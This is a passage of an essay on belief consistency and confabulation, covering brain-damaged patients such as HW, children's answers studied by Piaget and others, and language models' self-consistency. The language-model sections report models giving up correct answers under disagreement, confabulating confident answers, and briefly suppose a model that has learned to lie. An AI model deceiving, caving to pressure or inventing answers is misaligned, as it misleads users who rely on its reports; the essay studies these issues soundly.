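The word "some" is vague, and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett had already asked how anyone could set a standard short of perfection without being arbitrary. Cherniak answers that psychology sets the standard. People find some inferences much easier than others, and they have only a few of their beliefs in mind at any moment. A man who is thinking both that playing the trumpet always angers his landlord and that he is playing it now should conclude that his landlord will be angry. Missing that conclusion is a smaller failure if he never considered the two beliefs together. Lewis met this standard despite his inconsistent beliefs. If he had stated all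 three together and seen nothing wrong, there would have been more reason to doubt that he meant them.

Daniel Hoek takes up Cherniak's idea in a chapter of *Unstructured Content*, edited by van Elswyk, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues. He treats beliefs as answers to questions and holds that a minimally rational person need only avoid blatant inconsistency.

### Whether language models ought to be coherent

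People get this allowance because they have limited time and memory and still correct many of their mistakes. Language models also contradict themselves and have finite resources, but it isn't obvious that they should aim for consistency. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call things like toasters "arational" rather than irrational, because no norms of reasoning apply to them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norm of consistency applies to her and she breaks it.

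They begin with the idea that beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true. A woman who falsely believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but she could imagine the same thing without making one. They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. The picture is there because it helps to predict text, and a simpler but false one would be no worse if it predicted text equally well.

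Coherence norms don't apply to such a model either. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but the model learns from internet text that contains many, so requiring it to be coherent would mean requiring it to learn its data badly.

Hofweber and colleagues think this changes when developers train the model further for truthfulness, for example by rewarding answers that human raters judge truthful. In their view, truth then becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and so does consistency, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. They concede that raters can only reward what they believe, so the training may tie the model's states to truth less closely than the argument needs. They also assume that a model's internal states represent the world at all, which many critics deny.

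The norms they have in mind cover degrees of belief as well. To measure these, they ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at the probabilities it gives to possible replies:

credence in *p* = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.5 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasions. Its credence in *p* is then 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375. The method measures only what the model's answers reveal, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

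A coherent speaker's credences in a statement and its denial add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues defend this rule for models with an argument that philosophers first gave for people. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. We can score its inaccuracy by squaring each credence's distance from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. If *p* is true, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If *p* is false, it is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would score 0.405 if *p* is true and 0.605 if it is false. They are closer to the truth in both cases, so a speaker who aims at truth has a reason to prefer them.

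It is harder to say how well a given model meets these norms. When a model contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly, or it may be reproducing contradictions that it learned correctly from its data. To tell which, developers would have to train a model on text whose coherence they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report early results from a companion study that did this. The model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text, which they consider mostly encouraging for the idea that the norms have some effect. However, the results of methods for changing a model's beliefs fell far short of ideal reasoning.

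Hofweber and colleagues can disagree with Cherniak about whether a given model has beliefs. For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a model can have beliefs depends on the goal of its training. A model trained for truthfulness could still have beliefs, although irrational ones, if it constantly contradicted itself. Cherniak would say that it had none, because nobody could predict anything from them. He explicitly rejects the theory that people believe whatever they would affirm, because it places no limit on contradictions. The formula for credence is a more refined measure of what a model would affirm, so by Cherniak's standard it measures the strength of a model's beliefs only if we have other reasons to think the model has any.

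### Right by luck

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, ask whether a chatbot's inconsistency prevents it from knowing things. They chose 128 people with Wikipedia pages, from Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia, and asked seven large language models from 2023 for each person's date of birth. They worded each request in 32 ways that should not have affected the answer, for instance by swapping "date" for "day" or leaving out the capital letter at the start. They kept randomness as low as the settings allowed.

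GPT-4, the best of the models, gave the right date 54.4% of the time. When it gave the same date for all 32 wordings, that date was right 90.8% of the time. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, was perfectly consistent for 20 people but right for only one of them.

Jacomy and Borra interpret these results with the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Most philosophers add that she must not be right merely by luck. For example, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks to the spot and happens to find water there under a rock. His belief was true and seemed reasonable, but he didn't know there was water there.

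To apply this to models, they treat whatever a model asserts as a belief. They then argue that if trivial changes in a question's wording change the model's answer, any correct answer is luck, so the model doesn't know. If the answer is true and never changes, they rule out luck and grant that the model knows. GPT-4 gave 24 February 1955 as Steve Jobs's date of birth for every wording of the question, so by their standard it knew when he was born.

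The argument is more persuasive where it denies that the model has knowledge. When Jacomy and Borra repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the birthday of Jon Micah Sumrall, the singer of a Christian rock band, it gave dates from 1977 to 1980. Even if one of them had been right, a listener would have had no reason to choose it over the others. But requiring perfect agreement may be too strict, since a woman who knows her sister's birthday may still get it wrong once in 32 times if she is tired or mishears the question.

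Constancy doesn't rule out luck either. The patient who says "Tuesday" every day is right once a week. Falcon-7B's one correct constant answer would count as knowledge by Jacomy and Borra's standard, even though its other 19 constant answers were wrong. They do say they would welcome stricter ways of excluding luck.

They also deny that these models know what they know. When they asked ChatGPT whether it was certain of Sumrall's date of birth, it sometimes said yes and gave a wrong date, sometimes said only that it couldn't tell, and most often said it couldn't tell and then gave a date anyway. They argue that a model's statements about its own knowledge are outputs like any other, and so must be just as inconsistent. That doesn't follow, because a man who is hopeless at birthdays can reliably know that he is, and a model might likewise be more consistent about the limits of its knowledge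 than about the dates.

### Which conflicts a believer has to settle

Cherniak's condition is the form of internal consistency that these cases do not refute. A speaker can believe what he says without being consistent. But he must generally resolve a conflict, or have a reason to live with it, when he has the statements in mind together, the conflict is easy to see, and he knows the facts that create it. Lewis did not have his three beliefs in mind together, Pierre was missing a fact, and the preface writer has a good reason to live with the conflict.

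The same allowance can cover many of a model's contradictions. If a model says one thing while discussing tax law and something subtly incompatible while discussing economics, it has done no worse than Lewis. It is harder to excuse a model that gives different dates of birth for the same person when the question is reworded. Lewis's fragments were useful because each of them covered a range of situations. If every wording calls up a different fragment, so that a missing capital letter is enough to switch between them, then crediting the model with a belief about the date predicts only its answer to one exact wording. That would be no more informative than the theory Cherniak rejected, on which people believe whatever they would affirm. There would be more reason to say the model has a belief if, when shown two of its dates side by side, it settled on one and kept to it under new wordings.

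## A patient married four months with four grown children

In 1987 an interviewer presented two conflicting statements together to HW, a 61-year-old man with brain damage. An artery near the front of his brain had bled, and after surgeons clipped it, large areas of both frontal lobes lost their blood supply. These lobes lie behind the forehead and help people plan and check what they do. *Confabulation*, by the psychologist Morris Moscovitch, includes an excerpt from the conversation.

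HW first gave his age as 40, then 42, then apologized and said 62. He said, correctly, that he was married and had four children. But he said he had been married for about four months, when his records showed more than thirty years. He noticed the problem himself and laughed: "Not bad for 4 months!" He then gave the ages of his eldest and youngest as 32 and 22, which was nearly right.

When the interviewer asked how he had got these children in four months, HW said that he and his wife had adopted them. The interviewer wondered why a couple would adopt grown children straight after their wedding, and HW changed the story slightly, saying they had adopted two before the wedding and two since. He laughed again and agreed that this was "a little strange". The interviewer told him that, according to his records, he had been married for thirty years, and asked whether that sounded more reasonable.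 HW said no, and confirmed that he really believed he had been married for four months. He found the idea of a thirty-year marriage very strange.

HW added to his story as the interviewer asked more questions. He said that his parents had come to the wedding, his father aged about 95 and his mother about 85. In fact, both had died years earlier, in their seventies. When the interviewer remarked that 61 was late for a first marriage, HW said that it was his second. He said the first had been two years ago, when he was 50, and had ended in divorce. HW was a Catholic, and when the interviewer suggested that this would make a divorce difficult, he agreed and explained that the first marriage was invalid.

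HW shows that a confabulator can notice a conflict and resolve it. Mrs T could not connect her sentence about McKinley with anything else, but HW can connect his claims with other things he knows. He knows that a couple cannot have had a 32-year-old child in four months of marriage, that adoption would explain the child, and that a Catholic whose first marriage was invalid may marry again. By saying that he adopted the children, he removes the conflict with the date of his wedding, and so meets Cherniak's condition that a believer should remove some of the contradictions that come up.

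HW had two conflicting statements and good evidence about which one was wrong, but the evidence did not affect which one he kept. The man who thought he had arthritis in his thigh gave up his belief when his doctor corrected him. The imaginary sect member who thinks McKinley rose from the dead also explains a conflict away, but she had her explanation before anyone asked and would give it again next week. HW seems to have made his up as he went along. In this interview he did not particularly remember his wedding, while in others he described it in some detail.

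### Primary and secondary confabulation

Moscovitch calls HW's claim that he had been married four months a primary confabulation. It was his honest answer to a simple question. The adoptions, and probably most of what followed, were secondary confabulations, which a patient produces to explain away conflicts between a primary confabulation and other things he knows.

The secondary ones exist because the patient cares about consistency, at least a little. If HW had seen nothing wrong with having four grown children after four months, he would have had no reason to say that he had adopted them. His effort to agree with himself added several falsehoods to the original one, and a few of them clashed in turn. (A man of 61 was not 50 two years ago.)

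The distinction also bears on an old theory that patients confabulate to cover gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. *Stranger than Fiction*, which tells HW's story under the name Henry, describes him as filling gaps in his knowledge of his past with plausible hypotheses. Moscovitch thinks the theory fits the adoption story well enough but does not explain why HW said four months in the first place, when he could have said that he didn't remember.

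Confabulating patients often say "I don't know". *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, a 2015 review, considers the gap-filling theory refuted because patients give this normal answer when asked what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. In another experiment, confabulators were no more likely than other patients with memory loss to answer questions about invented people and things, such as a Princess Lolita.

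The refutation may be too sweeping. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) describes a patient, C, who confabulated unusually often in response to questions about his own past where the expected reply is "I don't know". So some patients do seem to fill gaps. But a general urge to answer everything would not explain why HW insisted, despite prodding, that he couldn't fix a typewriter or a camera. He said he could change a tyre, and described how.

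### Searching memory and checking the result

Moscovitch's own explanation starts from how healthy people remember. Sometimes a cue brings up a memory with hardly any effort. "Where is Paris?" works like this for most people. "When were you last in Paris?" usually does not, because few people store their memories with dates attached. They have to work the answer out, perhaps by recalling which job they had at the time or how old the children were. Moscovitch calls this strategic retrieval, and on his account it goes roughly as follows:

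1. The person uses what she knows to narrow down the question and find a better cue.
2. The cue brings up a memory automatically.
3. She checks whether the memory answers the question and whether it agrees with other things she knows, about herself and about the world.
4. If it fails the check, she starts again or gives up.

The third step, monitoring, checks for both kinds of consistency before the person speaks. Moscovitch thinks confabulation happens when a faulty search or a misleading cue brings up the wrong answer and the patient says it without checking it properly. Healthy people also often get wrong answers at the second step. They may have a vague feeling that the right answer is close, but they don't say the first thing that comes to mind.

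On this theory, a patient needs to retrieve something before he can confabulate. Moscovitch tested this informally by asking about landmarks in Toronto. One patient correctly placed the landmarks he knew well, said he didn't know the ones he had never heard of, and confabulated about those he recognised but didn't know well. The theory also allows for confabulating patients' most common error, giving no answer at all, which happens when the search fails before there is anything to check.

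It is less clear why HW's monitoring didn't stop him from saying four months, when he laughed at the result seconds later. On Moscovitch's theory, the check could be damaged but not absent, so that it catches an obvious conflict once he has said both halves. That would fit with his having corrected his age without help. But a theory that allows for a check of any strength can explain almost any single answer, so it needs tests on groups of patients.

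### Memories from a single word

Moscovitch and his colleagues gave people one cue word at a time and asked them to recall an event. In the personal version, with words such as "letter" and "lonely", it had to be a particular event from the person's own life. In the historical version, with words such as "battle" and "queen", it had to be from before the person was born. A single word is a poor cue, so both versions should require a deliberate search. If confabulation were only a disorder of personal memory, patients should have done well on the historical version.

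Each version had twelve words, and each answer could earn up to three points, depending on how detailed it was and whether it placed the event in time. The table gives the average scores out of 36, before and after the tester prompted for more, and the average number of confabulations.

| Group (number tested on personal, historical version) | Personal score, before and after prompts | Personal confabulations | Historical score, before and after prompts | Historical confabulations |
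|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults (9, 7) | 19.9, 24.4 | 0.0 | 24.0, 26.1 | 0.7 |
| Patients with memory loss only (6, 3) | 24.7, 31.4 | 1.2 | 21.6, 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Confabulating patients (4, 2) | 12.2, 22.0 | 9.0 | 6.0, 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Patient with damage at the side of the frontal lobe (1, 1) | 15.0, 21.0 | 1.0 | 12.0, 12.0 | 0.0 |

According to Moscovitch, the confabulating patients confabulated about history on about half of the trials. One patient answered "queen" with Victoria and, when the tester prompted him, added that she hadn't wanted to go to school one day, so now there is a holiday named after her. (Canada's Victoria Day celebrates her birthday.) Another responded to "assassination" with a story in which Goliath died by accident during a contest with David, involving Jesus, to find out whether a rifle shoots as straight as a slingshot.

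The patients with ordinary memory loss rarely did this, though their memories were at least as bad. That is good evidence that forgetting alone does not cause confabulation. The numbers are less reliable, because the confabulators' average for historical events comes from two people, and the group sizes in Moscovitch's text differ from those in his table. The scoring rules also reward detail and dating without mentioning accuracy, and one answer about a General "Custard" received full marks. These rules may be why the confabulators scored close to the healthy adults on personal events after prompting.

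Dates gave similar results. One of Moscovitch's patients knew that America was discovered in 1492 but then dated the Declaration of Independence to 1400. On repeated tests he put the start of the Second World War anywhere between 1940 and 1976, and its end anywhere between 1954 and 1979. His answers contradicted one another, but he wasn't picking years at random. He placed the events he had lived through within his own lifetime and those he hadn't in the distant past. A listener who knew nothing about the war could have learned from what his answers had in common that it happened during his lifetime, though not when. This is a small counterexample to the claim that an inconsistent speaker's answers are no evidence about the world.

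### Old memories that feel like the present

Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, also thinks that confabulating patients lack a check on their memories, but he describes a different check. His theory concerns patients who act on what they say. A woman of 58, in hospital after a burst blood vessel in the brain, was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, though the child was by then over thirty. A tax accountant walked out of the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting. These patients' ideas nearly always go back to something real. Schnider suggests that everything we see or hear stirs up old memories, and that a healthy brain quickly suppresses those that have nothing to do with the present. If this suppression fails, the patient takes an old memory for what is happening now.

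Schnider's group tested this with a long series of pictures, some of which appeared more than once. Patients had to say "yes" whenever a picture came up again. An hour later they saw the same pictures in a different order and had to count only repeats within the new series. By then every picture was familiar, so the patients had to tell whether they remembered it from the current series or only from the previous one. Wrong "yes" answers rose more from the first series to the second in every patient who confabulated spontaneously than in any other patient or healthy volunteer.

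A longer version had four rounds, with breaks of one, five and thirty minutes. Confabulators and other patients with memory loss missed similar numbers of the 28 true repeats in a round. But there were also 52 chances to say "yes" wrongly, and only the confabulators made more of these mistakes with each round. Schnider's group then followed eight confabulating patients over five years. Seven stopped confabulating, and the picture task was the only measure of memory or planning that reliably improved as they recovered.

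Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that this filter works fast. The response to a picture they had to disregard differed from the response to other pictures 220 to 300 milliseconds after it appeared, while the signs of recognising a picture came at 400 to 480 milliseconds. If Schnider is right, a memory has already passed or failed the check before the person knows what it is. That would help explain why evidence has so little effect on these patients. One of them, in hospital in Berne, admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux but said that he wasn't crazy and knew he was in Bordeaux.

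The two theories are partly about different patients. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a 2013 statement of Schnider's account, argues that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on tests of planning and self-control than others with equally severe memory loss. This counts against a general weakness of the frontal lobes as the cause. But Schnider's picture task did not predict which patients would give false answers when questioned. He treats those answers as a separate matter, while Moscovitch wants one theory to explain both them and the confabulations patients act on.

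HW could fit either account. His claim to have been married four months had been true decades earlier, so he may have mistaken an old fact for a current one. His children's ages, however, were up to date. Queen Victoria's school holiday is much harder to explain with Schnider's account, because it was never true.

In 2006 Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues compared the two accounts in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*. They argued that confusion about time was not enough to explain who confabulates, and found that confabulating patients also distorted fairy tales and Bible stories when they retold them. A tale like "Little Red Riding Hood" is not an event from a patient's past that could be mistaken for the present, so these distortions fit a general failure of monitoring better than a failure to sort memories by time.

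A third possibility is that patients lose track of where a memory came from. Discover magazine describes an experiment by Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), who read out 15 words and had people silently imagine 15 others from hints, such as a fruit beginning with A. The confabulating patients remembered the words well but wrongly said they had heard many of the words they had only imagined. Schnider would reply that a patient who can't suppress an irrelevant memory will also misjudge its source.

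All three theories implicate a similar part of the brain, so we can't use the location of the damage to choose between them. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a 2018 review, links confabulation to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, especially towards the back.

### Accepting false statements about familiar things

In an interview like HW's, the patient has to search his memory for an answer as well as check it. Kan and colleagues (2010), in *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation*, used a task that needs very little searching. They showed people statements about well-known facts, some with a wrong name or word, and asked whether each was true. Healthy people often accept such a statement if the wrong name is close enough to the right one. For example, they may accept that Moses took the animals onto the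 ark, even though they know it was Noah. The researchers varied the wrong words from closely related to the right ones to completely unrelated.

Everybody accepted more false statements when the wrong word was closely related to the right one. Brain-damaged patients, whether or not they confabulated, did worse on these statements than healthy people. But only the confabulating patients also accepted unusually many statements in which the wrong word was unrelated to the right one.

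So accepting a falsehood about the world is a poor sign of confabulation if the falsehood is close to the truth. How far an answer is from what the speaker knows matters more. This result is also the best evidence here for Moscovitch's third step, because the patients had the whole statement in front of them and only had to check it. The result is harder for Schnider's theory to explain, since it involved no memory of the patients' own pasts, but the theory was never meant for this kind of error.

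The same experiment complicates the use of "confabulation" for language models. Kim and colleagues took their term "semantic illusion" from this kind of research, and they keep "confabulation" for cases where the model lacks the information altogether, such as events after the end of its training data. If Kan's patients still knew the facts, as the healthy people did, then they lacked the check, and their confabulations would be more severe semantic illusions in Kim's sense. HW may also have still had the knowledge of his marriage. So for some patients, lacking the knowledge they claim to express has to mean being unable to retrieve it when they need it.

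### Confabulations nobody would notice

HW's story is memorable but misleading as an example because it is absurd. Moscovitch says that confabulations are easy to spot when they are plainly false, bizarre or self-contradictory, but that "just as often" a patient's story is coherent and fairly commonplace. The inventory story told by Hirstein's retired office worker is consistent with itself and with ordinary knowledge of the world. A doctor has to ask the man's family, or compare the story with what he has said on other occasions, to find out that he is confabulating.

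"Just as often" is a clinician's impression, not a count. It may be too low, because a doctor who mistakes a plausible story for a memory won't record it as a confabulation. Even as a rough estimate, it suggests that people can't reliably recognise confabulation by reading a single answer, however carefully.

It is less of a problem for the test of consistency across repeats and related questions, since comparing a patient's stories from different days is one of Moscovitch's own methods. If someone had asked the man with the shifting dates only once when the Second World War began, and he had said 1940, it would have looked like an ordinary mistake of one year. His other answers showed that he had no settled date in mind. But this method fails when a patient tells the same false story every time, and then only outside information will help.

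How patients react to a challenge is not a reliable sign either. Moscovitch reports that they may cling to the story or drop it to please the examiner, and don't seem to care much which. People with delusions, by contrast, defend an elaborate system of beliefs. He makes an exception for patients who are acting on their story. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) describes confabulators in general as strongly convinced that they are right and resistant to the truth. The accounts may differ because the researchers saw different patients. In any case, sane people who are sure of a mistaken belief will also resist, and polite ones may give in.

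### How language models change their minds

Researchers studying repair in language models can remove a model's earlier answer from the text it sees, which has no equivalent in people. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a town, for instance 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Then they gave it an answer from a made-up second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final choice. In half of the trials Gemma's first answer was still visible, and in the other half a pair of crosses replaced it.

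Gemma's final choice differed from its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice went against the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The visible answer contained no new information about the town, but seeing it made Gemma more confident and less likely to change its choice. When the researchers attributed the same answer to another model, the effect disappeared (31.3% with the answer hidden, 33.2% with it visible).

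The researchers gave Gemma an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma dropped the wrong answer in 74.5% of those cases, so it was not simply copying what it saw. It could correct an answer attributed to it when the right one was obvious, which HW could not do with the date of his wedding.

The other finding points in the opposite direction. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal reasoner who weighs advice by its stated accuracy. If *c* is the confidence in the first answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the new confidence should be:

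*c*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

Suppose a reasoner has a confidence of 0.8 in its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63, so it should be less sure but keep the answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice had close to the right effect, at 1.095 times the ideal.

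An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss, but when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still switched its answer more often than not unless its confidence was above about 0.77. Gemma initially answered around three quarters of these questions correctly, so if opposing advice changed 85% of its hidden answers, at least 60% of all its answers must have been correct ones that it gave up. Some of this switching was sensible, because the stated accuracy of the advice went as high as 100%.

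Moscovitch saw the same two reactions, clinging and giving in, in his patients. Gemma's reactions seem more orderly than theirs, since it changed its answer less often when it had been more confident, as one would expect of a speaker with some real information about the towns. But a listener can't tell from either reaction alone whether a given answer was a confabulation. A user who asks "Are you sure?" and gets an apology and a new answer has learned something about how sensitive the model is to criticism, but perhaps nothing about the first answer.

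The larger Gemma and GPT-4o behaved in much the same way, and so did o1-preview, an early reasoning model, as far as the researchers could test it. These models are all old now, and the size of the effects may be quite different in current ones. The experiment tested disagreement with an adviser. It didn't confront a model with two of its own conflicting statements, as the interviewer did with HW.

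### A clinical typology applied to a model

Psychologists most often divide confabulations into provoked and spontaneous ones. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea to Karl Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dreamlike, spontaneous confabulations from those a patient produces out of embarrassment at a gap in his memory. Later authors called the second kind "momentary", and Michael Kopelman renamed them "provoked" in 1987 because they usually come in reply to questions. Healthy people produce them too, for instance when pressed for details of a holiday they barely remember.

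*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) applies Kopelman's distinction to a small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The study estimates three features of confabulation: confident delivery from the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next words, storytelling from the amount of elaboration, and failed self-monitoring from the gap between stated and actual confidence. It uses these measurements together to sort answers into six categories. On 50 hand-labelled examples, the sorting reached an agreement of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

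The researchers collected 200 answers to trivia questions, with the model's reasoning switched on or off. Without reasoning, the model declined to answer 69% of the time and was right 3% of the time. With reasoning, it attempted every question and was right 17% of the time, but 66% of its answers were confabulations by the study's measures, 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. The study's point is that the model went from mostly refusing to mostly making things up, a change that would look like an improvement to a user who measured only accuracy.

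That is useful to measure, but results from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, are weak evidence about the leading models. The clinical labels fit less well, because every answer in the study was a reply to a direct question. In Kopelman's sense, all the answers were provoked, and the study uses "spontaneous" to mean something closer to "confident and elaborate". A confident, elaborate wrong answer could equally be a reasoned error, from a model that had learned a false belief from its training text and explained it at length.

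None of the three measurements involves asking the model follow-up questions about its answer. HW's first false statement, that he had been married about four months, was short and plain. He told the story only when the interviewer asked about the children.

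## Children who say the earth is flat, and whether they mean it

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1929), in *The Child's Conception of the World*, borrowed the interviewing method of psychiatrists to find out what children believe about such things as the sun, dreams and lakes. He had much the same difficulty as a doctor talking to HW. Young children seldom stay silent when they don't know something, and they can invent an answer with a perfectly serious face. Piaget sorted their answers into five kinds:

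- *Answers at random.* The child isn't interested and says whatever comes to mind. A child too young to add may say that three and three make 4, 10 or 100.
- *Romancing.* The child makes something up without really believing it, often for fun. One child asked why bears have four feet and at once replied that they had been naughty and God had punished them.
- *Suggested convictions.* The child takes the answer from the wording of the question, or tries to please the adult.
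- *Liberated convictions.* The question is new to the child, but she thinks about it and works out an answer from ideas she already has.
- *Spontaneous convictions.* The child had reached the answer before anyone asked.

Answers at random are close to confabulation, and so is romancing when the child ends up believing her own story. Liberated convictions are harder to classify, because the child makes them up on the spot but reasons her way to them. Piaget's group dropped a stone into a half-full glass of water and asked children why the water rose. Most hadn't known that it would, so they can't have had an explanation ready. But all those under nine said that it rose because the stone was heavy, and further questions showed that they were thinking only of its weight, not its size. They apparently based their new explanation on an idea they already had.

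To detect suggested and random answers, Piaget waited a little and then suggested something different, asked about related matters to see whether the answer had "roots", and put the same question in several forms. An answer that the child doesn't believe usually fails these tests. Romancing is harder to catch, because a child who is romancing invents more when he meets objections, and his inventions can have so many branches that they look like a settled system of beliefs. HW's adopted children would have done well on these tests too.

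Piaget concluded that he could recognise romancing only by comparing many children. He treated an answer as a genuine conviction if most children of the same age gave it, if it disappeared gradually as they grew older, and if traces of it survived in their first correct answers. The youngest children he asked about Lake Geneva said that workmen had dug it and filled it with water. Slightly older children still thought that men had dug it, but said that the water came from the mountains. Some children who knew that rivers had hollowed it out still insisted that the city was older than the lake, "because you must have the town before the lake".

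This is good evidence about children of a certain age, but it can't establish what any one child believes. Children can also give the same answer without believing it. Piaget admitted that if none of them understood a question about how the moon began, they might all invent the simplest story, that a man made it.

### Predicting the next wrong answer

With arithmetic, it is possible to identify the rule behind one child's mistakes. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, wanted to explain why a student makes a mistake instead of merely identifying it. They called systematic errors "bugs", after the programmers' word. Suppose a girl answers 26 to 52 − 38 and 44 to 63 − 27. The right answers are 14 and 36, so she may seem to be guessing. But both of her answers follow from one rule, which is to take the smaller digit from the larger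 in every column:

- 52 − 38: 5 − 3 = 2 and 8 − 2 = 6, so 26.
- 63 − 27: 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4, so 44.

If this is her rule, she should answer 44 to 81 − 45, because 8 − 4 = 4 and 5 − 1 = 4. If she does, it is hard to believe she is guessing, since she could have written dozens of other wrong answers. She should also get 68 − 25 right, because each upper digit is larger than the one below it. A teacher who set only sums like that one would think she understood subtraction.

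The girl's answers are a clear case of reasoned error. A successful prediction is better evidence of this than an explanation after the fact, because people can find a rule to fit almost any two wrong answers, but predicting the next one is much harder.

Brown and Van Lehn went on to ask in *Repair Theory* where bugs come from. By then their group had used computer programs to analyse thousands of students' work and had catalogued many subtraction bugs. On their theory, a student follows a procedure until she reaches a step she can't do, then improvises. They call this a "repair", though nobody has pointed out a contradiction to her. A child who can't borrow gets stuck at 2 − 8 in the units column of 52 − 38. She might swap the digits and write 6, or decide that nothing is left and write 0, which makes the answer 20.

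Van Lehn later found that many bugs are unstable. A student may show one bug on a test and another a few days later, with no teaching in between, or may switch bugs halfway through a page. The theory can explain some of this instability, because the gap in her knowledge stays the same while the way she works around it changes. For 81 − 45, we could predict that the girl will write either 44 or 40, but probably not the correct answer, 36.

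Someone who checked only whether the child repeated her answers would conclude that she was guessing, when she is actually improvising from a rule she has half learned. But the more answers a theory allows, the less a correct prediction supports it. If the theory allowed a dozen improvisations at every step, hardly any wrong answer the child gave would count against it.

### Sixty children and six earths

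Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, looked for a similar pattern in what children say about the earth. They asked 60 American first, third and fifth graders to draw the earth and to say what shape it is, whether it has an edge, whether people can fall off it and where people live. *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, a popular account of the study, describes the answers as haphazard at first, as if the children were making them up, until further questions revealed a pattern. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that most of the children had one of six "mental models", pictures of the earth that a child can use to answer questions.

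| Model | What the child thinks | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | The earth is a ball, and people live all over it. | 23 |
| Flattened sphere | The earth is round at the sides but flat at the top and bottom, where people live. | 4 |
| Hollow sphere | People live on flat ground inside a ball. | 12 |
| Dual earth | There is a round earth in the sky and a flat one that people live on. | 8 |
| Disc | The earth is a flat disc with an edge. | 1 |
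| Rectangle | The earth is a flat rectangle with an edge. | 1 |
| Mixed | The child's answers fit no single model. | 11 |

By this count, 49 of the 60 children (82%) were consistent. Only two of them thought that the earth was simply flat. The other 24 with wrong models seemed to have combined what adults had told them, that the earth is round, with what they could see, that the ground is flat and that things fall unless something holds them up. Vosniadou and Brewer argue that children invent the hollow and flattened spheres to reconcile the two, which would mean that they got the earth wrong because they were trying to be consistent.

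Sometimes an interviewer has to know how a child uses a word before he can tell whether she is consistent. A girl called Darcy said that the earth is round, agreed that it isn't when the interviewer used "earth" to mean the ground, and then said again that it is round. The anthropologist Tim Ingold argues that she never contradicted herself, because she used "earth" for the round thing and "ground" for the flat one. He reads Darcy much as Davidson reads the man who called a ketch a yawl. But most adults would also say that the earth is round and the ground under their feet is flat, so Darcy may not have believed in two earths.

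### Objections to the scoring

For each model, Vosniadou and Brewer listed the answers a child who held it should give. They counted a child as having the model if her answers matched the list with at most one deviation. For example, she could say that people look up to see the earth and still count as thinking it is a sphere with people all over it.

Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, objected that this procedure could create the consistency it was supposed to measure. Vosniadou and Brewer had revised their lists after looking at the children's answers. In the subtraction example, this would be like working out the girl's rule from all her answers, including 44, and then counting 44 as a success for the rule. Vosniadou and Brewer also accepted a child's model as scientific whether she drew people around the earth or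 inside it, and whether she drew the sky around it or above it. Some of their questions overlapped too, and a child who has just said that the earth has no edge is unlikely to add that you can fall off it.

Nobes and colleagues also had doubts about questioning children repeatedly. A child who is asked again may change her answer because she thinks the adult didn't like it. Or she may invent a consistent but wrong story, which would look like a mental model. The researchers therefore avoided repeating questions unless a child seemed not to have understood.

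### Four questions in East London

Nobes and colleagues defined the models before collecting any answers. They interviewed 167 children aged four to eight in East London, 82 from Gujarati families and 85 white. Each child chose a plastic ball, a ball with a flat top or a disc to show what the world is really like. An interviewer then asked whether you would fall off the edge if you walked for many days, whether people can live all over the world, and whether the sky is all around or only on top.

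Overall, 85% chose the ball, 67% said you can't fall off, 71% said people can live all over, and 53% said the sky is all around. Even among the four- and five-year-olds, 63% chose the ball. The Gujarati children were more likely to say you could fall off, but their smaller English vocabulary accounted for the difference.

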